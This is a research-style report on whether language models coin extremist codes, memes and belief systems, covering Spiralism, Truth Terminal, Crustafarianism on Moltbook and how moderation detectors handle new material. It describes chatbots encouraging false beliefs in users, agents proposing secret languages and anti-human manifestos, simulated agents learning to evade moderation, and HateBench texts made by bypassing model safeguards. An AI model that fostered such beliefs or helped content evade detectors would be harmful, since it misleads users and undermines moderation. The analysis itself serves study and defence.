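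For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Sociologists who specialise in these groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum and identified 1,401 insider terms on the incel forum and 399 on Stormfront. The model Llama 3.3 wrote definitions for samples of these terms, and experts graded the definitions.

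| Model and codes | Help the model received | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mostly American codes | None | 8.5% |
| | A hint that the meaning was secret | 29.6% |
| | A definition of coded language | 43.7% |
| | Both | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.3, incel forum | A definition of insider language | 44.7% |
| | Full instructions and ten example posts | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.3, Stormfront | Full instructions and ten example posts | 73.5% |

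GPT-3 explained 80.3% of the codes correctly at least once, so it usually contained the relevant information but needed prompting to produce it. It was correct in 56.0% of answers about codes from mainstream politics, compared with 29.4% for codes from the internet.

The example posts helped Llama in a different way, by letting it work out a term's meaning from how people used it. This worked less well on Stormfront, probably because many of its terms are acronyms or symbols, and context doesn't show what an acronym stands for. It also fails if the examples don't include the coded meaning. For one term, all ten posts happened to use the word in its innocent sense. That ambiguity is common enough that *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) presents a large collection of coded uses for training models to tell the two senses apart.

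Newer models have the same weakness with unfamiliar words. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on recent Korean words, most of them harmless. On average, the 13 proprietary models could define 34.7% of the words that appeared before their training data ended, but only 11.1% of later ones. Showing the models one sentence that used the word raised these figures to 51.7% and 31.2%.

Listing codes is harder than explaining them, because the model has to come up with the words. GPT-3 listed 153 of the 340 codes in the glossary, or 45%. It found 69.4% of those from formal politics and 12.9% of those from the internet. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that the model may have memorised articles that expose codes. If so, a model's list will lean towards codes that are already widely known and miss those that a group still keeps secret.

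A model asked for a list might also make up a code by accident. The study was not designed to detect this, because the researchers inspected only suggestions that appeared in at least 4% of the outputs, which would exclude a code invented only once. About a third of the suggestions they inspected were wrong. The most common errors were openly hostile statements about a group or phrases that often accompany a code, not new codes.

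### Coining a word and getting people to use it

A few lines of ordinary software can combine fifty adjectives and fifty nouns into 2,500 phrases like "damp evening". People often coin words by formula too. Of the 1,401 insider terms on the incel forum, 570 contain one of seven stock word parts, which members attach to almost anything. Experts counted these as real insider terms because members use them and recognise one another by them, however little thought went into each.

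Kim and colleagues directly tested whether models can coin words, using words that the model being tested couldn't define. In the first test, they gave a model the parts of a real Korean word and asked it to build a word from them, much as an English speaker might make "brunch" out of "breakfast" and "lunch". The proprietary models produced exactly the same word as people had in 37.4% of cases on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.6 sol, did so in 63.1%. Across the models, the words were formed by the same method people had used 82% of the time. Being given the right parts makes the task much easier, and the researchers describe it as reconstruction rather than free invention.

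The second test is closer to how slang arises. Four copies of a model played members of a community in which a real word had emerged, and talked over twelve episodes without being told to coin anything. The researchers then interviewed each copy separately and counted a word as established if at least two copies gave the same one.

In trials with three models, plain conversation produced a shared word in only 8% to 24% of sessions. When the researchers added a detailed social setting and a neutral reminder of how Korean forms words, the figure rose to between 88% and 94%. With this help, GPT-5.6 sol reached a shared word in every session, and in 47.4% of them it was the word that people had coined, even though the model couldn't define those words. But most of the coining depended on the help, which also affected the kinds of words produced. Abbreviations made up 32% of the simulated communities'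 words, compared with 16% of the human ones.

There were only 25 such words, and the copies had to describe their situation to outsiders, whereas coded language is meant to hide meaning from them. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to coded language. Their simulated users, under moderation, became better at both avoiding detection and getting their information across. In both studies, only copies of a model used the new language. As far as anyone has shown, the same is true of the languages that AI agents have proposed on Moltbook, a social network for such agents.

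No study appears to have traced a coded term from a model's output into use by an extremist group. This could have happened unnoticed, since someone who got a word from a chatbot would have no reason to mention it, and a researcher who later found the word on a forum would credit the forum.

There are still good reasons to expect it to be rare. A group has to hear a word many times, from people it trusts, before the word means anything, and any explanation that reaches new insiders may also reach outsiders. Chatbots could help with the first problem because their answers are so similar. If thousands of people asked for a code and most got the same one, as happened with the lighthouse stories, they would share a word without having met. But anyone else could then find the code by asking the same question, and even a successful code would only reword the narrative.

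### Who makes the memes now

Jihadist propaganda used to look fairly uniform because unofficial outlets copied the style of official media offices. This was already changing before video generators became common. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at West Point, counted 93 unofficial groups and outlets that support ISIS, in which younger supporters make material ISIS has not approved. Generators have made it much easier for them to produce pictures and films. According to Pugnana's *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (2026), one person can now make hundreds of short videos, often with free versions of commercial software. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes apparently AI-made images from several ideological camps, including the far right.

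Speed matters most just after an event. On 29 July 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England. Less than three hours later, according to CREST, an account on X posted an AI-generated image that presented Muslim men as a danger to British children, with a slogan about protecting them. The post got around 900,000 views. The account attached an old accusation to a new event, which is elaboration at most. Someone with photo-editing software could have made a similar picture, but probably not as quickly.

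*Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism online, is the most detailed account of AI-made extremist memes. It defines "slop jihad" as cheaply made, partly or wholly AI-generated content that celebrates jihadist groups and attackers. Over six months, ISD researchers found 150 such videos on TikTok from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views combined. By 8 September 2026, all 71 accounts were inactive.

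ISD sorts the video makers into three groups. Some support ISIS or al-Qaeda and want official material to reach a wider public. Others belong to an online fandom for mass killers and admire attackers who murdered Christians. The rest are attention-seeking trolls with no particular ideology. They watch and share one another's videos.

The table shows what changed in these memes and in two related cases. The vegetable example comes from Pugnana, and the newsreader example comes from a study by ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism.

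| Meme | What is new | What is old | Who chose the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers placed in football crowds or dance videos | Format, and a younger audience | The attackers and the praise for them | App makers and earlier users set the scene; the supporter picked the attacker |
| Official propaganda redrawn as a cartoon | Style | The message and usually the images | The supporter, who picked the original and the filter |
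| SpongeBob as an ISIS fighter | Moving cartoon scenes | The enemy, the scenes from ISIS videos, and SpongeBob memes from 2021 | The supporter |
| Vegetables re-enacting ISIS videos | Characters | The scenes and a slogan | The maker, who followed a popular and originally harmless AI genre |
| Animated newsreaders for ISIS | Format | The propaganda they present | The producer, partly in response to complaints |

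None of these memes has a new enemy or plot, and neither do earlier examples. The news site Context reported on videos in which familiar cartoon characters sing ISIS anthems, and 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* describes how AI changes the presentation of people whom supporters already revered.

If anything, the videos now contain less doctrine. ISD found that they rely less on ideological messages than on the glorification of violence. Some put the jihadist behind the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka next to the Christchurch gunman, who murdered Muslims. This resembles recombination because it takes figures from two movements hostile to each other, but it has no plot, since all that connects the two men in the videos is that both killed many people.

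AI accounts for only part of the change in style. ISD dates the start of the change to 2020 and 2021, when young jihadist supporters began to borrow jokes and imagery from the far right. AI generators came later and made the style much easier to imitate. It is unclear how far the style has spread. The researchers found their 150 videos by searching for names and hashtags they already knew and by following TikTok's recommendations, so the sample is not representative, and they could easily have missed unfamiliar kinds of memes.

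### Who made the creative choice

In the cases above, people seem to have made nearly all the important choices. A supporter decided to show a certain bomber in a football stadium, and the software generated visual details such as the light on his jacket. Even the supporter's contribution was small, because stadium videos were popular with ordinary football fans during the World Cup.

Other makers do more of the work themselves. An analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes an ISIS supporter who combined AI images with hand-drawn art and photo editing, and who openly stated the aim of making varied and unique content. When some viewers objected on religious grounds that the animated newsreaders had recognisable faces, the producer obscured the faces in later videos. Other viewers then asked the producer to remove the full-body figures too. The generator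 could draw a newsreader either way, but people decided which version was acceptable.

The organisations have tried to steer this, with limited success. ISD's *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda* (2026) reports that ISIS media have published guidelines on using AI. The younger makers of "Slop Jihad" ignore them, which is another sign that the new style comes from these makers.

However, researchers see the finished videos and almost never the requests behind them, so they usually can't tell from a video whether its maker thought of the idea or picked it from a chatbot's suggestions. A vague request, such as "a funny video about the band", also leaves more of the content to the model, including the joke, than a filled-in template does.

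A model could also start a meme by mistake, if people turned one of its errors into a code. For example, a gardener might ask an image generator for a pumpkin with its fingers in its ears and get one with eleven fingers. The other gardeners might find this funny and start signing their letters with an eleven. By autumn, only people on the allotments would know that the number means "down with the band".

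## Belief systems that began in chatbot output

Since 2024, at least three doctrines that began in chatbot output have gained followers or imitators: a mock religion about an obscene photograph, a mystical creed about spirals, and a lobster-themed faith on a social network for AI agents. None is violent. They are the closest known cases of a model inventing something that others then took up, although in each case it is debatable how much the model invented and how many people believed it.

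### Truth Terminal

In early 2024 Andy Ayrey, an AI enthusiast from New Zealand, began long conversations with Claude Opus, a new model from Anthropic. According to Pirate Wires, he raised subjects such as consciousness and disappearing into the void, and gently pushed the model to go further. To free up his evenings, he then set up two copies of Claude to talk to each other without him. He gave one copy instructions full of ideas about self-awareness and told the other to imitate a computer. He published their conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

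In roughly a third of the about 9,000 conversations, by Ayrey's account, the two copies arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, they wrote the "Goatse Gospels". Goatse is an obscene photograph that people in the early 2000s tricked one another into opening, and the Gospels present looking at it as a way to understand the nature of existence.

Ayrey was delighted and, with the help of another copy of Claude, wrote a mock-scholarly paper about religions made by AI, using the Gospels as its main example. He also fine-tuned a model to talk like him. A coding error filled its training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests, so the model came out much cruder than he had intended. He called it Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X in the summer of 2024, where it promoted the Gospels and made fart jokes. The investor Marc Andreessen gave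 it $50,000 in bitcoin.

That October, the account posted about an imaginary species named after the photograph. Within about an hour, somebody was promoting a new cryptocurrency with the same name. Ayrey publicly asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the coin, and it did. The coin's total value peaked at $1.3 billion. Scammers and fans created thousands of other coins in the bot's honour. The account had 8,000 followers after a week and eventually had about a quarter of a million.

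The model connected the photograph with mysticism. Even this connection may not have originated entirely with the model, because Ayrey had at some point asked Claude for jokes about the photograph, and it is unclear whether he did so before or after the Gospels appeared. People did almost everything else. Ayrey wrote the starting instructions, picked one conversation out of 9,000, trained a model partly on its theme and gave that model an audience. He later added a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency, and told Pirate Wires that he doesn't let it post some things. The coin was made by a stranger and bought by others.

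The Gospels recombine old ideas. Ayrey compared them to "Birds Aren't Real", a spoof conspiracy theory, and described them as gnostic mysticism with the photograph at its centre. Joke religions about absurd objects are not new, though possibly nobody had combined gnostic mysticism with this photograph before. Ayrey thinks that most new ideas recombine old ones and that language models are therefore unusually good at producing new ones.

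The number of people who sincerely adopted the doctrine is unknown and could be close to zero. The money shows that the theme spread, but people may buy a coin only because they expect to resell it at a profit.

### Spiralism

Spiralism appeared in many people's separate chatbot conversations in the spring of 2025, whereas Truth Terminal's audience followed a single account. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes groups on Reddit and Discord whose members believe they are having spiritual experiences with chatbots. They keep encountering the same words, such as "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice", and above all the symbol of a spiral.

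Adele Lopez, who documented and named the phenomenon, manually reviewed hundreds of Reddit accounts. Lopez found almost nothing matching the pattern before January 2025, a few cases over the next three months and a surge at the start of April. Typically, a user announced that their chatbot had woken up and began posting long manifestos that the chatbot had written. Many users then started a forum or website. Some also circulated short texts meant to bring out the same sort of character in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few of these texts on a newer model, and about half worked.

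Most cases began with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Lopez mainly suspects an update to the model in late March, because a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations arrived on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the surge. The surge subsided in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. After users protested, the company restored it within days.

#### Why separate users reached the same themes

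Some users were upset to find strangers posting what they had thought were their own insights, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied one another. But insights from people who use the same chatbot aren't independent of each other. The spiral may be a stock image in chatbots' mystical writing, much as the lighthouse keeper is a stock character in their stories. Ayrey's two copies of Claude had drifted into discussing Eastern religion a year earlier, so the tendency towards mysticism isn't limited to one company's models.

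People could also have picked up the themes from one another. Once the first manifestos were online, a user could have read one, forgotten it and steered a chatbot towards the same themes. Ruling this out would require complete conversations from people who had not seen the manifestos, and Lopez found few complete conversations of any kind.

Both explanations probably apply. If so, Spiralism is a real case of strangers getting the same vocabulary from a chatbot before they met and later recognising one another by it. For code words, this has only been a possibility.

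The models produced most of the vocabulary and nearly all of the manifestos. Users held long, sympathetic conversations with them, provided places to post and copied texts from one chatbot to another. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots were probably imitating cultish language in their training data. The material also resembles New Age writing and science fiction about machines that become conscious, and it borrows symbols from alchemy.

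Some of the chatbots' messages consisted entirely of such symbols and emoji, which followers regarded as a language. Lopez asked several models to translate one message without giving its source. Several of the translations shared broad themes, such as transformation and freedom from constraint, but differed greatly in detail, and one model responded that the message had no meaning. A code that conveys only a mood would be of little use for giving instructions, but it could still show who belongs to the group.

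#### The limits of the evidence

Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between about 2,000 and a few tens of thousands in total. Even the lower figure is an extrapolation. People who post manifestos on Reddit are probably not typical of people who have mystical conversations with chatbots, and one person decided which accounts fitted the pattern.

Lopez's most controversial claim is that many of these chatbot characters behave like parasites, because they encourage false beliefs in their users and get the users to spread them. Some readers who replied online objected that the users took part willingly and might see themselves as helping a fellow being, so "misguided altruism" would be a better description. Others argued that a chatbot reflects and amplifies half-formed ideas the user already has. One reader traced parts of the creed to experiments with earlier models, and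 another complained that Lopez gave no data to support the claim that most cases were harmful.

The first two objections are the most relevant to invention. If users brought the ideas, the models mainly elaborated on them. Lopez's evidence can't exclude this in any single case, and Lopez lists an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors of who was affected. But it is unlikely to explain all the cases, because the users ranged from grandmothers to software developers, and Lopez judged that most were not the sort to start such a project by themselves. Lopez also doesn't think the chatbots were running an organisation. According to Gizmodo, Lopez rejects the word "cult" because the AI systems don't coordinate with one another and people organise themselves around the output.

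Spiralism's doctrine recombines familiar mystical and science-fiction themes, and it is so vague that it is hard to say what would count as a new claim in it. But it is better evidence than Truth Terminal that people adopt beliefs that began in chatbot output. Its followers posted about it for months, often dropping everything they had posted about before, and most had no cryptocurrency to sell.

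### Crustafarianism

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. These agents are language models connected to software that lets them act without waiting for each instruction. Most agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, a program that runs the agent at intervals and gives it files that describe its personality and record its memories. People could read the site but were not supposed to post there.

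On 29 January an agent announced that the Church of Molt was open, with 63 "prophet" seats still available. Accounts of how the religion began differ. ForkLog reports one owner's claim that his agent devised the faith, wrote the theology and built a website while he was asleep, and had gathered 64 prophets by morning. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* credits an agent called RenBot, which took the title "Shellbreaker". Fortune (2026) reports that the religion soon had five tenets and a scripture, the "Book of Molt".

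*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) summarises Crustafarian theology: consciousness is a kind of moulting, backup copies of an agent's personality file offer life after death, and the god is a lobster called Lorb. The Crustafarian community had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in 900 of the 137,485 posts on Moltbook in the nine days studied. Religious talk in general was more common. The same study found 50 communities with a religious theme. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) sorted 232,000 posts by subject, and one of the 16 most prominent topics was marked by words like "sacred", "church" and "covenant".

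Even the count of 51 subscribers may overstate how many people were involved, because one person could run any number of agents. A security breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have.

The religion's lobster imagery came from people. OpenClaw's earlier names included a pun on "Claude" and "claw", and it was briefly called Moltbot. The religion's name echoes Pastafarianism, the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, but its subject matter is newer. Agents do lose their memories between sessions unless they write them down, and according to the scripture quoted by ForkLog, an agent is only what it has written itself to be.

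Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that developers had finished training the models used on Moltbook before the site opened, so anything accurate that agents wrote about it must have come from their files, their instructions and one another's posts. Crustafarianism therefore combined old religious forms with circumstances that hardly any earlier text had described. Its idea that memory loss is a form of moulting seems better described as recombination, because explaining loss as renewal is one of the oldest religious practices. A generous judge could still call the idea an invention, since it is a new explanation of a new misfortune.

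#### Did the agents convert one another?

A religion spreads when believers change what other people think and do. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents on Moltbook influenced one another in a similar way. They used embeddings to check whether an agent's writing became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it, comparing the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average it did not, and the results were much the same for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on.

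They also tested whether agents learned from votes. They took each agent's posts in groups of ten and compared the most and least popular posts in each group with what the agent wrote next. The agents' later posts did not become more like the popular ones. The agents also did not agree on who the site's influential members were, and some referred to members or posts that did not exist.

These averages could easily miss a conversion. Suppose an agent writes one Crustafarian post among its next 20, and that post's similarity to the one it read is 0.7 instead of the usual 0.1. The average over all 20 rises by only 0.03. The method can therefore show that agents did not change their general habits, but not that they never picked up a story. According to Brach and colleagues, earlier research did find that agents shifted towards the kind of content that got upvotes.

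Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, offer an explanation that could reconcile these results. They inspected OpenClaw's code and concluded that what an agent writes depends mainly on the text it is given at that moment, including its personality file, its stored notes and the posts it has just read. An agent can therefore use a theme in one post and drop it in the next. The theme may survive on the site because other agents read and reuse it, even if none of them keeps it for long.

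The agents' conversations were too short for them to develop a doctrine together. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than one comment in a thousand was a reply to a reply, and that just over half of all comments were exact duplicates. Half of the communities with any posts were active for less than two hours.

#### Hidden human direction

Many observers doubted from the start that agents had founded a religion by themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* warned that a human might have prompted any especially interesting post. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) called the site "digital theatre", and HackerNoon quotes Cohney as saying the religion was "almost certainly not them doing it of their own accord". The breach had also shown that people could post directly as any agent.

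Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence on the agents from the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes agents at regular intervals, so an agent should post fairly regularly unless its owner intervenes. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.

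Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had made headlines. The site was offline for a few days after the breach, and every agent needed new login details afterwards, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Factor by which its share fell | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 | Human |
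| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88 | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48 | Human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.22 | Human |
| Affectionate talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.93 | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55 | Mixed |

After the shutdown, mentions of Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of posts to 0.18%. Li takes this as a sign that people had been keeping the religion going. But mentions of "my human" fell even further, and Li attributes that phrase to the instructions Moltbook gave every agent. Casual social posts of all kinds also became much rarer. A fall after the shutdown therefore doesn't show who was responsible for a theme.

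The timing score can also mislead. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. If its owner's computer is off over a weekend, so that seven gaps between posts last 4 hours and one lasts 52, the score rises to 1.59 and the agent counts as human-influenced, although nobody has told it what to write. Because the score describes an agent's whole history, it can't show who wrote any particular post.

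Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method but describes it inconsistently. In one passage the human-influenced agents return first, and in another the autonomous ones do. Li also gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, although the reported start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

Li also considers the founding post's absurd humour and exact numbers typical of a human writer. That is weak evidence, given what two copies of Claude had written about a shock photograph two years earlier.

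Lewis accepts that people were behind many of the site's manifestos and cult leaders, but argues that some agents acted automatically. One posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one, faster than anyone could type. Such timing proves that software produced the text, but the owner may still have helped choose the subject. The owner who said he was asleep could also have done this, since owners can write their agents' personality files beforehand.

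A person may well have suggested Crustafarianism, wholly or in part, but the published evidence doesn't establish this. The founding agent's instructions and activity log would be much better evidence than its posting times.

#### The agents' languages

Reports that agents were inventing a private language caused some alarm in the first days of Moltbook. Of the six themes in Li's table, private language declined least after the shutdown. Li takes this as a hint that agents may have kept the theme going partly by themselves. However, Li's figures count mentions of the subject, so they could include proposals for a language that no agent ever used.

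Lewis describes a more concrete example, in which an agent coined a pronoun for an artificial language, meaning roughly an "I" assembled from a summary of an earlier self. The word is well made, because English has no pronoun for a speaker that has lost its memory and read its own notes. It isn't coded language in the sense used here, since the agent explained it in public and it carries no hostile meaning. Some agents also recombined old ideas in a rather impressive way, adapting the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet into a model for checking whether software and memories could be trusted.

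### What carries over to extremist movements

The table shows which of the five parts of an extremist narrative appear in the three doctrines and in the anti-human manifestos from Moltbook. Of these, the manifestos come closest to extremism.

| Doctrine | In-group | Grievance | Enemy and plot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goatse Gospels | People who get the joke | None | None | Contemplate the photograph |
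| Spiralism | Users and their "awakened" chatbots | Chatbots lack memory and rights | Usually none | Spread the texts and campaign for AI rights |
| Crustafarianism | AI agents | Loss of memory | None | Keep backups and write scripture |
| Anti-human manifestos | AI agents | Human control | Humanity, which rules openly | Get rid of human influence |

The three doctrines with some claim to originality have no enemy. The manifestos treat humans as the enemy, an idea that comes from a century of stories about robot uprisings. Such anti-human posts were also rare. Zhang and colleagues counted 646 of them, compared with 13,644 pro-human posts, and found that the anti-human ones were often satirical.

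A few hostile or rebellious posts had very high scores, but these scores are poor evidence that others took up their ideas. Three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site came from a group of four accounts that Ning Li identified. Those accounts wrote about a third of all the comments collected, and they posted nearly all of theirs on a single day. Li believes that one operator probably controlled all four.

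Post-training, which makes chatbots agreeable, probably explains much of the lack of enemies. In Brach and colleagues' data, anger was the dominant emotion in only 63 posts. When no one steers them, today's chatbots seem to drift towards mysticism and questions about their own nature, so a mystical creed about AI is much easier to get from them than a new hatred. A model fine-tuned on hostile material might drift elsewhere, as Truth Terminal did when an error in its training data made it crude.

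The division of labour between person and model is more likely to carry over to extremist narratives. With Truth Terminal, a person chose one text out of thousands, presented it well and found it an audience. A propagandist could do the same with a hostile text, and the model would not need to identify its own best ideas. Spiralism suggests that a doctrine can also grow without a propagandist, if a popular chatbot gives many people similar ideas and they find one another online. For an extremist doctrine, a widely used chatbot would have to produce hostile stories unprompted for ordinary users, and its developer would have strong reasons to notice and correct this.

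Followers of these belief systems share only some motives with people who join extremist movements. Spiralism offered companionship and a sense of importance, as extremist groups do. But people risk little by writing poems with a chatbot, and may even profit from buying a joke coin, whereas those who join a movement that demands hostility can lose their friends, their jobs or their freedom. The agents on Moltbook risked nothing, so their subscriptions are weak evidence of what people would do.

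Existing extremist movements would also be less receptive to a doctrine invented by a model, because their members expect familiar enemies and language, while the early followers of Spiralism had no orthodoxy to defend. A hostile invented doctrine might therefore do better with a new group than with an old one. Such a group might also avoid publicity. People were able to study the three doctrines described here largely because they grew in public and their followers were eager to be noticed.

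## What new material does to detection systems

To spread an extremist narrative beyond a private chat group, someone has to get it past the software that platforms use to screen posts. This software relies on old posts, so new material can be harder to detect. How much harder depends on the kind of detector and on what is new about the material.

### Four kinds of detector

Hash matching finds copies of known files and hardly anything else. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The platform keeps a database of the hashes of known propaganda and checks the hash of every upload against it. With the strictest type of hash, changing one letter of a file produces a completely different string, so a known leaflet would get through if somebody corrected a spelling mistake in it. Looser types give similar hashes to similar images, so a resized picture still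 matches.

A word list can flag a text however new its narrative is, provided the text contains a listed word. If "tuba" is on the list, the software flags the original leaflet, the later story about the librarians and the drains, and the band's summer concert programme, but it misses "damp evening" because that phrase isn't listed. Real lists have the same problems. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) points out that Hatebase, a popular collection of slurs, includes "India", which people almost always use to mean the country. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a false-positive rate as high as 76% for keyword matching used to separate hate speech from merely offensive language.

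A trained classifier detects combinations of words that were typical of the hateful posts in its training data. It should recognise rewording and elaboration, and most recombination, because the familiar enemies are still there. Invention is harder to recognise. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) blanked out one word at a time to find which words most influenced three detectors. Many were names of identity groups or disparaging words such as "inferior". An invented story about inspectors who make the kilogram heavier need not contain either kind of word.

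The newest detectors are language models that check a post against a written policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a fairly small one, with nine billion parameters, that classifies a post in less than a fifth of a second. Moderators can change what it looks for by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) instead searches a library of past decisions for similar cases and classifies the post by a vote of their labels. Moderators update it by editing the library.

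Whether a policy-reading model catches an invented story depends largely on the policy's wording. A rule against blaming the brass band for crop failures would miss the inspectors' story. A broader rule against blaming any group for other people's troubles and calling for its expulsion would catch it, but would also flag many angry letters about parking wardens.

The table gives the results one would expect from how each detector works.

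| Detector | What it keeps from the past | What it should still catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Fingerprints of known files | Copying | Everything beyond small alterations |
| Word list | Known words and phrases | Any story that uses a listed word | Old stories in unlisted words |
| Trained classifier | Word patterns from labelled posts | Rewording, elaboration, most recombination | Codes, and invented enemies in mild language |
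| Policy-reading model | General knowledge from training, plus the policy | Potentially all five degrees | Secret codes, and stories the policy doesn't cover |

### New wording and new meanings

"Damp evening" is new wording for a known meaning. The moderators already have a rule about hostility to the band, so the detector only has to learn that the phrase refers to it. The inspectors' story has a new meaning, so the moderators may have no label that fits, even though any current language model could summarise it accurately.

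Recent models handle new wording fairly well. *New Terms, New Toxicity* tested detectors on 490 Chinese sentences that used innocent-looking new expressions in a harmful sense. Five commercial moderation services caught between 0% and 26% of them. GPT-4o caught 56%, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash caught 92%. A small Qwen model improved from 62% to 93% after the researchers trained it to look up unfamiliar expressions on the web. But they included an expression only if its harmful meaning appeared on the first page of search results. A code that only insiders understand would not have qualified, and a web search would not help the model with it.

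New words can also change a detection system's verdict when they have nothing to do with hate. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, including harmless ones such as "doomscrolling". The verdicts should have stayed the same, but six of the 20 models changed theirs more than 10% of the time.

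No comparable test of new enemies or plots seems to exist, and building one with existing labels would be awkward. The eight detectors in *HateBench* look for attacks on people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or a similar trait. Inspecting weights and measures is an occupation, so a detector that applied such a definition perfectly would not flag the story. A separate rule against threats might, but only in versions that call for chasing the inspectors out of the county.

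Broader definitions of extremism can produce false positives. In *Beyond the pale*, researchers searched training data with several models, each built around a different definition. Every model found some extremist texts, but also flagged texts that the researchers judged not to be extremist on close reading.

### HateBench and its follow-up

*HateBench* was the first systematic test of hate speech detectors on model-written text. Shen and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for positive, neutral and negative remarks about 34 identity groups, with and without bypassing the models' safeguards. After leaving out refusals, they labelled the remaining 7,838 texts by hand, 3,641 as hateful and 4,197 as not hateful, and ran eight detectors on them. The best detector, TweetHate, had an F1 score of 0.864.

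The study attracted attention because the detectors did much worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. The score for Google's Perspective, for example, dropped from 0.878 to 0.621. False alarms explain much of the drop, so it does not by itself show that newer models write subtler hate speech. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. GPT-4 also used a more varied vocabulary, but neither difference involves new ideas. The requests were for short remarks about familiar groups, so the benchmark tests rewording and at most some elaboration.

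In a follow-up study, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these results still held. They ran nine detectors, including a newer one from OpenAI, on the original texts and on 10,953 new texts from nine models. Both studies took the human posts in the table from the same collection of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube posts.

| Detector | HateBench texts, 2025 | Same texts, 2026 | New model texts, 2026 | Human posts, 2025 | Human posts, 2026 |
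|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.742 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI's newer detector | – | 0.838 | 0.891 | – | 0.520 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.679 | 0.484 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.660 | 0.549 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.558 | 0.472 |

Six of the eight original detectors scored within 0.02 of their earlier results on the original texts. The new texts were not much harder for the detectors, but the hateful ones all came from GPT-3.5 and small open models. GPT-5-nano and the open model GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, and neither did GPT-4, which had produced 321 for the first study. Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still do significantly worse on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they had no hateful GPT-5 text with which to measure how much the detectors would miss.

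The labels are also less certain than in the first study, because GPT-5-mini assigned nearly all of them. Its labels matched human labels on 86.4% of the original texts and 87.6% of a sample of the new ones. OpenAI's detector may have ranked first on the new texts partly because it was scored against labels from another OpenAI model.

A detector usually scores each text, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as hateful. Becker and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on their data. A platform can't do this for new material because it has no labels for it yet. With their cut-offs, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including some in which the speaker was glad to be gay. This problem disappeared with the original study's cut-offs. Most hateful text still gets past these detectors when it is deliberately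 altered, and OpenAI's newer detector catches altered text only slightly better than its predecessor.

### How classifiers age

Classifiers usually perform worse as the time gap widens between the posts they were trained on and the posts they judge. When Ali and colleagues ran a well-known set of models from 2017 on newer posts, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. *ParsHate* (2026) tested a Persian-language classifier trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023. Its F1 score was above 88 out of 100 on other posts from 2020 to 2022, but in the mid-50s to mid-60s on posts from 2013 to 2015.

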